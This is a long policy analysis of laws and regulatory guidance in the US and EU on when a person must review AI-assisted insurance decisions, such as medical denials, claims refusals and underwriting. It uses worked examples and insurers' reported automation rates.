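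| Texas | Finding care unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental | The new section names nobody; it only bars software | Administrative support and fraud detection; recommendations are disputed | Yes |
| Maryland | Denying, delaying or modifying care in utilization review | The health care provider required by existing law | Support the review, with reporting and quarterly checks | Apparently yes |

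All four laws mainly restrict decisions against the patient. An Arizona insurer could let software approve all 20 physiotherapy sessions, because the medical director's duty arises only before a denial. California's law is slightly less clear. Its ban covers denying, delaying and modifying care, and another provision lets ordinary staff approve requests. But the new text also allows only a clinician to make "a determination of medical necessity", which could include an approval. That sentence refers back to the older rule on denials and modifications, so it seems not to cover approvals.

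Partial approvals are harder to classify. An insurer that approves 12 of 20 requested sessions has modified the request, and in California a clinician must make that decision. Arizona's text refers only to denials. An insurer could argue that it approved the treatment at a lower level, but the patient would answer that it denied eight sessions. The patient's argument seems stronger, because otherwise an insurer could avoid involving the medical director by approving a single session.

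The laws also don't cover refusals for non-medical reasons. Software can still reject a claim because the patient's coverage ended in March or because the plan excludes the service. If a language model misreads the date of treatment, as one misread the plumber's handwritten 8, the patient may lose a valid claim without any clinician seeing it.

Many Americans with health cover through their job fall outside these laws. Larger employers often pay for their workers' treatment themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Federal law on employee benefits largely exempts such plans from state insurance statutes. Two people with cards from the same insurer could therefore have different rights to a doctor's review, depending on how their employers fund their plans.

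Other states have chosen weaker wording. Nebraska's prior authorization law, in force since January 2026, bars insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary solely on the basis of an algorithm, much as the first Texas bill would have done. An insurer can more easily satisfy such a rule by having someone look briefly at the algorithm's recommendation.

### Arguments for and against requiring a clinician

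These laws had broad political support. The Texas Senate passed its bill 30 to 0 and the House 116 to 13, while the Maryland Senate voted 47 to 0.

Doctors and hospitals did much of the campaigning. The California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) describes SB 1120 as a bill the association sponsored. Its president, Tanya Spirtos, argued in a statement published by the California Senate that AI has a place in health care but should never replace a trained physician's "expertise and compassion". The Maryland Hospital Association's *House Bill 820* (2025) gives that state's bill "strong support". Supporters mainly argue that an algorithm has too little information about the patient. A record may list a knee operation without showing that the patient lives alone on the third floor and can't yet manage stairs.

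Supporters also claim that the harm is already visible. In the Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims*, Michael Dunn, a doctor in private practice, says that denials produced by insurers' algorithms are often obvious because they don't follow clinical logic. Patients have made related allegations in lawsuits against large health insurers. Dunn sees denials that outsiders don't, but no one can tell from an illogical letter alone whether software or a hurried employee produced it. Doctors and hospitals also earn more when insurers approve more treatment. They may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to want figures like those Maryland now collects.

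The arguments on the other side concern cost, delay and human error. The cost depends almost entirely on how long a review takes. If an insurer issues 60,000 medical-necessity denials a year and a doctor spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take 10,000 hours, or nearly six full-time doctors at 1,800 hours a year. At one minute each, a single doctor could finish them in about seven months. The four laws set no minimum time, so an insurer under pressure to save money can cut the cost with shorter, worse reviews.

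Review costs can also affect which requests insurers refuse. If a doctor's review costs $60 and the treatment costs $50, the insurer saves money by approving the treatment even when it is useless. Customers eventually pay for this through premiums. The effect should be limited to cheap treatments, and some patients would consider it an improvement.

The objection that human review causes delay is weaker where software can approve requests alone, because straightforward approvals don't wait for a reviewer. Patients still wait if the software can't approve their requests, including some who should get their treatment. In California, insurers must usually decide within five business days of receiving the information they need, or within 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. An insurer with too few reviewers would miss these deadlines, and the state can fine it for each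 failure.

Human error is a stronger objection. Doctors get tired, disagree with one another and overlook things in long files, so a legal duty to involve one doesn't guarantee a correct decision. But this is mainly an argument against making doctors work without software, which none of the four laws clearly does. An insurer could, for example, use software to check every refusal a doctor proposes and point out test results the doctor may have missed. Even the strict Texas wording seems to allow this, because the insurer would be using the software to question refusals, not to make them.

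### Medicare Advantage and the WISeR pilot

State laws on utilization review generally don't apply to Medicare, the federal health programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the federal government pays private insurers to provide cover. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets the rules for these plans.

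Those rules also distinguish refusals from approvals. If a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request on medical grounds, a physician or another appropriate health professional with relevant expertise must review the request before the plan issues its decision. The plan must also base its decision on the individual patient's circumstances. In guidance from February 2024, CMS confirmed that plans may use algorithms to assist with decisions as long as they follow these rules. In CMS's example, a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it can't end the care based on the prediction alone and must first look at the patient's actual condition.

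CMS later proposed further rules on AI for these plans but left them out of its April 2025 final rule. The existing duties apply regardless of the technology, so the omission did not permit plans to let software refuse care.

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has historically required little prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS started a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other software to review requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes, nerve-stimulating implants and some knee surgery. A provider may skip the advance request, but then faces a review before Medicare pays.

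CMS lets software support these reviews but requires a licensed clinician to make any final decision that a service doesn't meet Medicare's coverage requirements. The pilot's basic arrangement is therefore the same as that of the state laws. However, CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for their performance, so a fully qualified clinician working for one may still know that approvals earn it nothing. CMS can audit decisions and penalise bad ones, but requiring a clinician to decide does not itself remove the incentive to deny coverage.

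### Home and motor insurance

If the family with the burst pipe lived in Ohio or Georgia, no comparable statute would entitle them to have a person examine their claim before the insurer refused it. State laws on unfair claims practices, many of them based on a model from the NAIC, the state regulators' association, typically forbid an insurer to misrepresent what a policy covers or to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation. An insurer might well breach the second rule by rejecting the kitchen claim on the basis of two photographs, whether software or a human handler made the decision.

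The size of the loss does not easily justify this difference from health insurance. In California, a health insurer needs a clinician to refuse a $900 course of physiotherapy, but American state law seldom specifies who must refuse a $90,000 claim after a house fire. The adjuster in the rotten cabinet case had to judge how long the wood had been wet, which weakens the argument that medical necessity requires professional judgment while property claims depend on facts and policy wording. Health insurance also has a well-organised profession that wanted the decision reserved for its members, whereas loss adjusters have no lobby of that size.

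Florida has come closest to ending the difference. Bills in its 2025 session would have required a "qualified human professional" to decide on any refusal of an insurance claim, in full or in part, and would have stopped insurers from relying on software alone. In the kitchen claim, an insurer could still have paid the €4,300 automatically, but a person would have had to decide on the €600. The bills failed, and legislators reintroduced the idea for the 2026 session in House Bill 527 and Senate Bill 202. It is unconfirmed whether either became law.

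State legislators also face pressure from the federal government. Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, reports that President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". The White House said it would spare laws that protect consumers, and by June 2026 it had not indicated that it had taken any state to court. States could probably argue that laws on insurance denials protect consumers. Arizona's law may be the safest because it never mentions AI, which makes it difficult to challenge as an AI law.

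### The model bulletin of December 2023

Outside health insurance, state regulators have mostly relied on guidance about how insurers should govern their AI systems. The NAIC drafts texts that states may adopt, but it can't make law for them. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that about half the states had adopted the bulletin in full or in part by April 2026.

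The bulletin reminds insurers that existing insurance laws apply to decisions made or supported by AI, and says each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI systems. It resembles EIOPA's Opinion in Europe in this respect. The insurer's controls should match the risk to consumers. To judge that risk, the insurer considers the nature of the decision, the type and degree of possible harm, how much people are involved in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain the outcome to the customer, and how much it relies on outside suppliers.

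Human involvement is therefore one factor among several, with no fixed weight. If software sorts incoming photographs and a handler examines every claim, the insurer may need only modest controls on the software. If software refuses claims alone, the insurer should test it more thoroughly and monitor the results more often. A regulator could accept the second arrangement, but in California a health insurer cannot lawfully refuse coverage on medical-necessity grounds without a clinician, however well the software performs.

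Under this approach, an insurer can justify lighter controls on its models by saying that people are closely involved, so it has a reason to exaggerate what those people do. If its handlers accept every recommendation, customers get neither careful review nor careful testing. Regulators therefore need to be able to check what the handlers do.

In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators that the most consistent answer he gets from insurers about governance is that there is a human in the loop. According to the minutes in NAIC (2026), he said that most of this came up in conversation and that he had not seen much documentation. His account shows how easily an insurer can give that answer, but it can't show how common real review is, because AM Best doesn't collect such information systematically.

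### The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

The NAIC has been developing questions that examiners can use to find out how insurers govern AI in practice. It first called them the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, then renamed them the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement because the old name had caused confusion about their purpose. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the Supplement is not a certification, a rating or a new law. According to Hilton's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, regulators don't have to use it. But an insurer that receives the questions during an examination can hardly ignore them.

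The Supplement has four questionnaires, which the NAIC calls exhibits.

- Exhibit A asks how many AI systems and models the insurer uses, and for what.
- Exhibit B asks how the insurer governs them, including systems from outside suppliers.
- Exhibit C asks about individual high-risk models.
- Exhibit D asks about the data that models use.

Exhibit A of version 5.0, which the NAIC published in August 2026, divides the insurer's work into areas such as underwriting, claims, utilization review and fraud. For each area, the insurer counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that have a material financial impact. A model directly affects consumers if it automates a decision about them or helps a person make one. The insurer must therefore count a claims model even if a handler approves its recommendations.

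Under Exhibit B of that version, an insurer should explain, for systems with a direct consumer impact, whether there is a human in the loop, whether the system handles high volumes, and how the insurer finds and corrects errors. It should also state whether it reduced staff when it introduced the system. If an insurer has cut its claims department from 60 handlers to 15 but still says that a handler reviews every refusal, an examiner has good reason to ask how long each review takes.

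#### From the pilot to version 7.0

The pilot began in March 2026, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Twelve states took part: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate inquiry. Each state could change the questions or add its own. Mondaq reports that the pilot covered life, health, property and motor insurers.

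Insurers' trade groups had objected before the pilot started. Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, describes heavy criticism at a meeting in December 2025. A comment letter that the NAIC published on version 2.0 asked regulators to drop Exhibit D because it would be "overly burdensome" to complete by hand and some of the requested data were unclear. During the pilot, companies often received several parts of the questionnaire at once, according to a summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Version 5.0 suggests that examiners may wish to start with Exhibit A and go further only if the answers call for it.

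The regulators gave the public 30 days to comment on version 5.0 and 14 days on version 6.0. Trade associations, vendors and consultants sent more than 20 letters in the second period, which ended on 30 October. Version 7.0 followed, and Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes how much of their advice the regulators took.

The industry's biggest success is that regulators may now exclude older statistical methods (generalised linear models, rule-based systems and fixed formulas) from all four exhibits. The reasoning is that regulators already see these models when insurers file their rates. That makes sense for motor insurance prices, but much less for a fixed rule that rejects claims, because a rate filing shows how an insurer sets prices, not how it handles claims. Even a simple, fully transparent rule can reject thousands of people's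 claims without anyone looking at their files.

The questionnaires for insurers also became shorter. Exhibit C no longer has a separate question on agentic AI or one on "proxy relationships", where a harmless-looking piece of data, such as a postcode, stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. Exhibit D remains but now covers only the data used in high-risk models. Insurers that already have an inventory of their AI systems can ask the examiner to accept it in place of Exhibit A.

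The regulators didn't change their position on other points. They can exclude older models but don't have to, so insurers can't count on an exclusion. They also kept a broad definition of an adverse consumer impact. Insurers wanted it limited to impacts that violate regulatory standards, because otherwise a lawful premium increase or a decision not to renew a policy could count. The broad definition seems more useful to an examiner, who often can't know whether a decision was lawful before looking at it. In Exhibit B, regulators still ask how insurers discover staff using AI tools without permission, and insurers fear this will cover ordinary office software.

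Version 7.0 also adds questions examiners may ask about whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it, and which changes to a model trigger a new approval. It adds prior authorization to its examples of a direct consumer impact, and includes new guidance on human review, covering the reviewer's authority and qualifications and whether the review process works. Legal 500 notes that examiners may ask for documents to support what managers tell them, though existing NAIC handbooks still govern when such support is necessary.

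Under Version 5.0, regulators will keep the answers confidential as far as each state's law allows, so a customer whose claim has been refused can't look up whether the insurer's claims handlers ever overrule the software. However, an examiner who finds a problem can make the insurer fix it for everyone.

The NAIC planned to adopt version 7.0 at its autumn meeting, which took place in Dallas from 14 to 17 November 2026, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). Adoption is unconfirmed, and the Legal 500 article, dated 18 November, still describes it as a plan. Even if the NAIC adopted version 7.0, each state's regulator decides whether and how to use the questions.

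### Colorado and California

Colorado has gone further than the model bulletin. A 2021 law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate, for instance by race or disability. The state's Division of Insurance adopted governance rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to private motor and health insurers in 2025. Mondaq wrote in 2026 that implementing rules "have yet to be adopted". That can't be true of these governance rules, but it may refer to a separate draft on testing life insurers' models for discrimination.

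The Colorado rules for life insurers require documented oversight of models and data, up to board level. They don't require an underwriter to confirm each refusal. That fits their purpose, because discrimination often can't be seen in a single file. Each refusal may seem reasonable to the underwriter who reviews it, and only a comparison of thousands of outcomes would show that the model refuses one group more often than others with similar risks.

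California's strict rule on denials covers only health care, but the state is now considering what to do about insurance more widely. Its new solvency rules require insurers to assess how AI, among other risks, could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). Those rules address an insurer's overall ability to pay claims and don't specify who decides a particular claim.

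The state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, has also opened a consultation on consumer safeguards for AI in insurance. His department is surveying consumers, insurers, researchers and technology developers, and will hold an online public workshop on 15 December 2026, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*. The department says the responses will inform future regulation, but it has not committed to requiring a person to confirm refusals in home or motor insurance.

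## Where the line between front-office and back-office automation falls

The European and American rules mostly apply to kinds of decision, such as refusing treatment or pricing life cover, while insurers tend to automate by department. So far, insurers have used generative AI mostly in the back office, but tools that customers never see often need no less human checking than those they do. How much validation a task needs depends on how badly a wrong output would harm the customer, and on whether anyone would notice in time to correct it.

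### Five tasks and what they can do to a customer

Software that extracts data from a doctor's report for a life insurer works in the back office. It makes no decisions, and the applicant probably doesn't know it exists. But one misread line can lead the insurer to refuse the application, as happened with the plumber's handwritten 8.

Ranking claims by urgency can put customers in danger even though the software refuses nobody. Suppose a storm brings in 3,000 claims and the insurer's handlers can open 150 a day. They reach the 100th claim on the first day and the 2,400th on the sixteenth. If the family ranked 2,400th has a ceiling about to collapse but described it calmly, the ranking has put them in danger without anyone making an adverse decision. Having a person confirm all 3,000 positions would use up the time the ranking was meant to save. It makes more sense to open a few dozen claims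 near the bottom of the list each morning and to move any customer who reports a danger to the front.

Some rankings also involve sensitive judgements about people. *Get claims smart*, by the reinsurer Swiss Re, describes a tool for disability claims that uses factors such as motivation and coping skills to identify which claimants most need personal support. A claimant whom the tool wrongly ranks low may get less help returning to work, and won't know why.

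A fraud score is also internal, but it can do more harm than any of the other outputs here. A high score can delay a family's claim by weeks, and under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score may itself be a decision if the insurer follows it closely. The family can't correct a score it doesn't know about. Low scores also matter because they release claims, including some dishonest ones, for automatic payment. Software can score every claim without human involvement, but a person should review the file before the insurer treats a customer as a suspect.

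Drafting a refusal letter can be one of the safer jobs for software when a handler has already examined the claim and decided to refuse it, because she knows what the letter should say. She still has to read it, since a letter that gives the wrong reason or leaves out the right to complain can stop a family from challenging the decision. The risk grows if the software writes the letter before she decides. The draft then works as a recommendation, because she can send the finished refusal with one click but has to start from scratch to pay the claim.

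A voice agent that takes claims by phone is an extreme case of front-office automation. It mostly records details such as the date, the cause, the damage and a phone number. It can read the answers back for the caller to correct, whereas a life insurance applicant can't correct data extracted from a medical report. Answering callers' questions is more dangerous. If a caller asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe and the agent wrongly says no, she may hang up without claiming, which leaves the insurer with no claim, refusal or complaint to review. Someone should therefore listen to a sample of the calls that end without a claim.

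### An extraction error that the reviewer can't see

The 45-year-old life insurance applicant with treated high blood pressure has a 14-page doctor's report, and page 9 contains the line "Father: heart attack at 44". Software turns the report into a form with 40 entries, and under "heart attack" it enters "yes, at 44". A fixed rule then applies the insurer's ratings manual, which in this invented case requires the insurer to refuse anyone who has had a heart attack before age 45. The underwriter receives a one-page summary that recommends refusal.

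She is experienced, has the authority to overrule the software and isn't in a hurry. She checks the summary against the manual and finds that the recommendation follows. She also notices that the applicant answered "no" to the question about heart attacks on the questionnaire. But applicants do leave things out, and a doctor's report normally counts for more than a questionnaire, so his answer, though true, looks dishonest to her, and she confirms the refusal.

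She would have had to read page 9 to find the error, and the insurer introduced the summary so that she wouldn't have to. An auditor who compares her decision with the summary will conclude that she applied the manual correctly. Her agreement also lowers the override rate, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. The applicant could quickly expose the mistake if the letter mentioned a heart attack, but not if it mentioned only "medical reasons".

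Such errors can be common even when the software is good. If it gets 99.5% of entries right and errors occur independently, the chance that all 40 entries in a report are right is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one report in five contains a mistake. Across 10,000 applications, about 2,000 entries would be wrong. Most won't matter, but if one in fifty changes the outcome, about 40 people will get the wrong decision.

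Before each refusal, a person can compare the entry that led to it with the page it came from, without rereading 10,000 reports. If the software recommends 600 refusals a year and each comparison takes three minutes, the checks take 30 hours a year. They won't catch errors in the applicant's favour, such as a real heart attack that the software missed. To catch those, the insurer needs to compare a random sample of accepted applications with the original documents.

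### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

The AI Act contains the most detailed legal attempt to separate minor tasks from consequential ones. Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category even though their purpose is on the Act's list. The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, gives four grounds, any one of which is enough:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
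- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment on the list.

A system that profiles people is high-risk regardless of these grounds. The provider makes the assessment itself and must document it before putting the system into service. The text as it stood in May 2026, before that July's amendments, also required the provider to register the system.

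The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how narrow these grounds are. It is unconfirmed whether a final version has followed. Narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting documents into categories and spotting duplicates. Scoring or ranking the data goes beyond that, as does labelling a document as "useful" or "less useful". Preparatory work includes indexing and searching. In the Commission's view, software that produces a specific recommendation on a case goes beyond preparation because the recommendation plays a decisive role.

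Extraction from a medical report therefore seems exempt, since it does little more than turn text into a form. But the European Commission says that several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. If the extraction software feeds an underwriting model, the combination is high-risk and the extraction loses its exemption. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable. The law firm Gowling WLG says that breaking a system into modules won't avoid the classification, and the same applies to a group of agents that work together. This approach sensibly addresses the case of the father's heart attack, where the extraction was harmless until another system relied on it.

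The exclusion of profiling leaves life insurers even less room. Using a blood pressure reading to predict how long an applicant will live is profiling, while copying the reading into a form is not. Most software that helps an underwriter judge an individual applicant probably involves profiling.

Adding a human reviewer also doesn't take an insurer's system out of the high-risk category. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. It can help show that the task is narrow or preparatory, but human oversight is otherwise a duty that comes with high-risk status. An underwriting model is in the same category whether it runs fully automatically or an underwriter confirms every recommendation.

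The exemptions don't matter for the other four tasks when those tasks concern claims, because claims handling isn't on the Act's list. According to the European Commission, software that handles complaints about life and health policies isn't on the list either. Fraud detection gets no separate exemption when it is part of an underwriting system, but a distinct fraud system falls outside the list. An insurer could still apply the Commission's reasoning to claims, because a fraud score that leads to a refusal influences the outcome just as much as an underwriting score does.

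### EIOPA's criteria and an American dispute

For systems outside the high-risk category, EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) gives insurers criteria for judging impact. They include how autonomously the system acts, how sensitive its data are, how many customers it affects (and how many of them are vulnerable), and whether it could lead to discrimination. Insurers should also consider whether the cover is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. People can't legally drive without motor liability insurance, so an error there does more harm than an error in phone insurance.

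EIOPA's criteria distinguish consumer-facing from internal use, but the internal uses EIOPA has in mind are those "that do not involve decision-making with a direct customer impact". A fraud model for motor injury claims is internal, yet it uses medical data, concerns compulsory cover and can delay a payment. By these criteria, it needs much more oversight than a website chatbot that tells people where to find the claims form.

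EIOPA's approach also differs from the AI Act's in how it treats human review. Autonomy is one of EIOPA's criteria, so requiring a person to confirm each output lowers a system's expected impact, and the insurer may then need fewer other controls. That is reasonable if the person can catch the system's errors. In the example of the misread report, the underwriter could not catch them, so the software was in effect more autonomous than the insurer's description would suggest.

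American regulators and insurers argued over where to draw this line in December 2025, while the regulators were revising their questionnaire on insurers' use of AI. Draft minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) record that Karin Gyger of the American Council of Life Insurers suggested excluding algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. Amanda Theisen, a regulator from Iowa, replied that such systems do influence decisions, even if they might not make them. Mary Block of Vermont agreed, and the group left the text unchanged.

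The life insurers were right that a large company may have hundreds of assistive tools, many of them trivial, and that listing them takes time both sides could spend on the few that matter. But their proposal would have removed the wrong tools. A model that recommends refusals would come off the list as soon as a handler had to click "confirm", while a fully automatic acknowledgement email would stay on it. Without the model on the list, an examiner would have no reason to ask whether the handler's review was real.

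At the same meeting, David Snyder, who represented property and motor insurers, said that back-office operations are not regulated and that the questions should focus on what regulators oversee. Daniel Mathis of Iowa answered that regulators were concerned with insurance operations. The NAIC group accepted an edit that focused the pilot on AI in regulated insurance practices, partly meeting Snyder's request. That edit allows a payroll system to be left out, but document extraction for claims is harder to exclude because state law regulates how insurers settle claims and doesn't exempt the steps that customers can't see.

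The questionnaire still counts models that only help a person decide as having a direct impact on consumers. Eric Ellsworth, a consumer representative at the NAIC, had opposed a firm division between direct and indirect risks because one can become the other. The misread medical report supports his objection. The extraction tool's stated job is only to fill in a form, so an insurer could honestly list its impact as indirect.

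### "Software may approve, only people may refuse"

Some insurers let software approve claims but allow only a person to refuse them. Germany's exception for granted requests and the American state laws on medical denials draw roughly the same line.

There is a good case for letting software pay claims in full but requiring a person for refusals. An insurer that wrongly pays €300 can absorb the loss and may later find it in its accounts. A family that is wrongly refused €4,300 may go without a kitchen for months and never learn that the refusal was a mistake. The insurer has much more reason to fix software that pays too much than software that pays too little, so requiring a person for refusals adds a check on the errors it has less incentive to correct. The arrangement also saves time, because if software can pay 6,000 of 10,000 claims in full, handlers can spend their day on the other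 4,000.

Claims that the insurer approves for too little money are harder to deal with. Suppose a driver's car is beyond repair. Similar cars sell for €9,000, and software offers her €7,800. She never named a sum, so the insurer records an approved claim and no refusal, but she is €1,200 short. The insurer could split the kitchen claim and send the unpaid part to a handler because the family had named a sum. For the car, it would need an outside benchmark, such as advertised prices, and a person to look at offers well below it.

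Delaying a claim can do as much harm as refusing it. Software that isn't allowed to refuse a claim can still leave it unpaid, and the claims it can't approve will often be those with a handwritten invoice or an unusual cause. If handlers take six weeks to reach them, some customers will give up. Software can have the same effect by repeatedly asking for more documents. An insurer that follows the policy should therefore measure how long unpaid claims wait and how many customers abandon them, because an understaffed claims department can refuse few claims and still leave many unpaid.

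Wrong payments also harm other customers, who eventually pay for them through premiums. North Carolina's insurance department puts the cost of fraud at roughly 20 cents of every premium dollar, according to Insurance Business' *Generative AI rewrites the playbook on insurance fraud*. That figure is a rough estimate at best, since nobody records the frauds that succeed, and it covers all fraud, not just what automatic payment lets through. The German insurer Allianz says its Insurance Copilot reduces overpayment and so leads to better prices for all customers, though the company has an interest in saying so.

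Whether a person should check payments depends mostly on their size. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mainly through its app, reports that its cost per pet claim fell from $65 to $14, presumably referring to the cost of handling the claim rather than the vet's bill. If the whole $51 saving came from removing people, a human check would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than $51 in wrong payments per claim. If 2% of the money is wrongly paid, a check could prevent an average of at most $4 per claim on $200 claims and $400 on $20,000 claims. The calculation changes once dishonest customers learn that nobody looks at small claims, so even an insurer that pays them automatically should have people examine a random sample.

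The policy is least useful in underwriting, where approval doesn't always benefit the applicant. Software that accepts the 45-year-old at double the standard premium has approved him, but if he can't afford that price, the effect is much the same as a refusal. The European Commission recognises this in its draft, where risk assessment includes setting exclusions, deductibles and limits as well as denying cover. To apply the policy consistently, a life insurer would have to let software accept people only at standard terms and have an underwriter confirm anything worse.

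### Why nobody validates each motor premium

In practice, insurers approve the motor pricing model and let it produce quotes alone, although that logic would also require a person to confirm every premium above some standard price. Insurers have a better reason than cost for leaving quotes to the model.

A reviewer who sees one quote has almost nothing to check it against. Suppose the model gives a driver a 6% chance of a claim this year and an average cost of €7,000 per claim. The expected cost is 0.06 × €7,000 = €420, and adding €180 for expenses and profit makes the premium €600. Whether this driver has an accident doesn't show whether €600 was too much or too little. The 6% describes a group, so to test it an actuary has to take 10,000 drivers with the same prediction and check whether about 600 of them made a claim.

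Individual review could even make prices less fair. If one reviewer cuts a driver's premium from €600 to €550 and another leaves an identical driver's at €600, two people with the same risk pay different prices only because different reviewers handled their files. Detecting discrimination also usually requires comparing many quotes.

European law already provides for validation at this level. EIOPA notes that insurers need a process for approving their products, must test them before sale, with scenario analyses where relevant, and must keep monitoring them afterwards. The annex to its Opinion adds that some statistical measures of fairness, which compare outcomes between groups, can conflict with the actuarial principle that customers with the same risk should pay the same price. Someone has to choose between the two for the whole model.

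A sound model can still produce a wrong price from wrong facts. If software misses five claim-free years in a driver's record, the driver pays too much, even though the insurer has tested the pricing thoroughly. Drivers should therefore be able to see the facts behind their quotes and have a person correct them. The insurer can also hold quotes far outside the usual range, such as a premium of €9,000 for a small family car, until someone has checked the data.

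### What insurers say they have automated

Insurers' own figures show no common answer to how far automation should go. The differences appear even within one company.

Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to A$500 for food that spoiled during a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* illustrates the process with an imagined customer who loses A$250 of food. One AI agent plans the work and another protects the data. Others check the policy, confirm that a storm took place, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. A seventh reviews the process and writes a summary, which a person uses to decide whether to pay. Allianz says that "payout decisions are never automated", that the customer's claim reaches this final review within five minutes, and that the project has cut processing and settlement time by 80%.

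The company describes this as automatic "back-office" processing, although the agents do everything except make the final decision. The person who makes that decision relies on a summary written by software, as did the underwriter who never saw page 9. That matters less here because a customer can lose at most A$500. The Allianz group reports that processing time fell from around seven days to less than one, while Allianz Australia (2026) says only that the system "has the potential to" reduce it.

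Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that software handled 49.7% of the group's German pet insurance claims in 2025 with no person involved. Allianz doesn't divide this first-hand figure for straight-through processing into payments, reductions and refusals. The article says customers can always reach a human contact. In the Australian claims, it says, the system passes potential rejections to experienced handlers, who are trained in how to challenge its recommendations.

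Lemonade goes further, stating in its annual report that as of 31 December 2025 its claims bot took 96% of first notices of loss without human involvement and that roughly 55% of claims were fully automated. People therefore still handle almost half of claims at some point after intake. The bot passes on claims that it isn't authorised to settle or that raise concerns. Lemonade also says that claims are often "paid or declined" by the bot within seconds, which doesn't fit a policy of leaving every refusal to a person. It doesn't say how many claims the bot declines or on what grounds, but some may be simple cases where the loss is below the deductible.

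The two rates, 49.7% and about 55%, aren't closely comparable, because one covers pet claims in a single country and the other covers a mix of renters, home, pet and car claims in several. Both are self-reported, and no outside body appears to have checked them. Lemonade at least published its rate in a formal report to investors, who can sue over false statements. Vendors that advertise higher rates seldom define what counts as automated, so their figures are best treated as unverified.

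Other insurers use software mainly to point people to cases. Swiss Re's corporate insurance arm handles more than 40,000 claims a year, some with thousands of documents. According to Swiss Re's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims*, its ClaimsGenAI tool produced over 1,000 alerts about possible irregularities in its first year and found hundreds of cases in which someone else might have to reimburse the loss. People decide what to do with the alerts. If each alert concerned a different claim, the tool flagged about 2.5% of a year's claims. Swiss Re says that a "significant share" of the alerts led to savings, but it doesn't say how many were false, which would concern honest customers.

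In Britain, Aviva's chief executive, Amanda Blanc, said in March 2026 that a virtual agent would be able to take a simple claims call "from beginning to end" by the summer, Insurance Times reports. It is unconfirmed whether the agent went live. The phrase refers to the call, not the claim, so a handler could still decide every payment under the plan.

The best-known underwriting example is Hiscox, a London market insurer that has used AI to prepare quotes for terrorism and sabotage cover. The often repeated claim that this cut quoting time from three days to three minutes is unverified. The customers are businesses, usually with a broker who can compare offers, so a poor quote harms them less than it would harm a person seeking life cover.

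Only 36% of British consumers would accept fully automated claims handling in return for cheaper cover, according to research by the consultancy KPMG that Insurance Times published in April 2026. Among those aged 18 to 24, 66% said they would pay more for a guarantee of human involvement, compared with 31% of people over 65. People may choose differently on a price comparison site than in a survey, but the age difference is evidence against the idea that resistance to automation will fade as younger customers replace older ones.

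### Sorting the decisions

The table below applies the test of customer harm to eleven decisions. "Automatic with sampling" means software acts alone and people regularly check a selection of the results. No law prescribes this exact division, and stricter rules, such as California's for medical refusals, take priority.

| Decision or step | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filing documents and marking exact duplicates | Automatic | A mistake causes a short delay, and someone will probably notice it |
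| Acknowledging a claim and giving a reference number | Automatic | The message changes nothing about cover or payment |
| Paying a small claim in full | Automatic with sampling | The customer gets everything claimed; sampling protects other customers from fraud and overpayment |
| Extracting data from a medical report | Automatic with sampling | Most errors are harmless, but a person must compare the decisive entry with the original page before any refusal |
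| Ranking claims by urgency | Automatic with sampling | Checking every rank would cause delay; samples should come mainly from the bottom of the list |
| Taking a claim by voice agent | Automatic with sampling | Callers can correct the notes; samples should include calls that end without a claim |
| Quoting a motor premium | Automatic with sampling, after people approve the model | A reviewer can't judge a single price, but can judge thousands together |
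| Paying less than the customer claimed | Human validation of the unpaid part | The shortfall is a refusal, even if the file says "approved" |
| Refusing a claim, even under a simple rule | Human validation | The customer bears the loss, and the facts behind the rule may be wrong |
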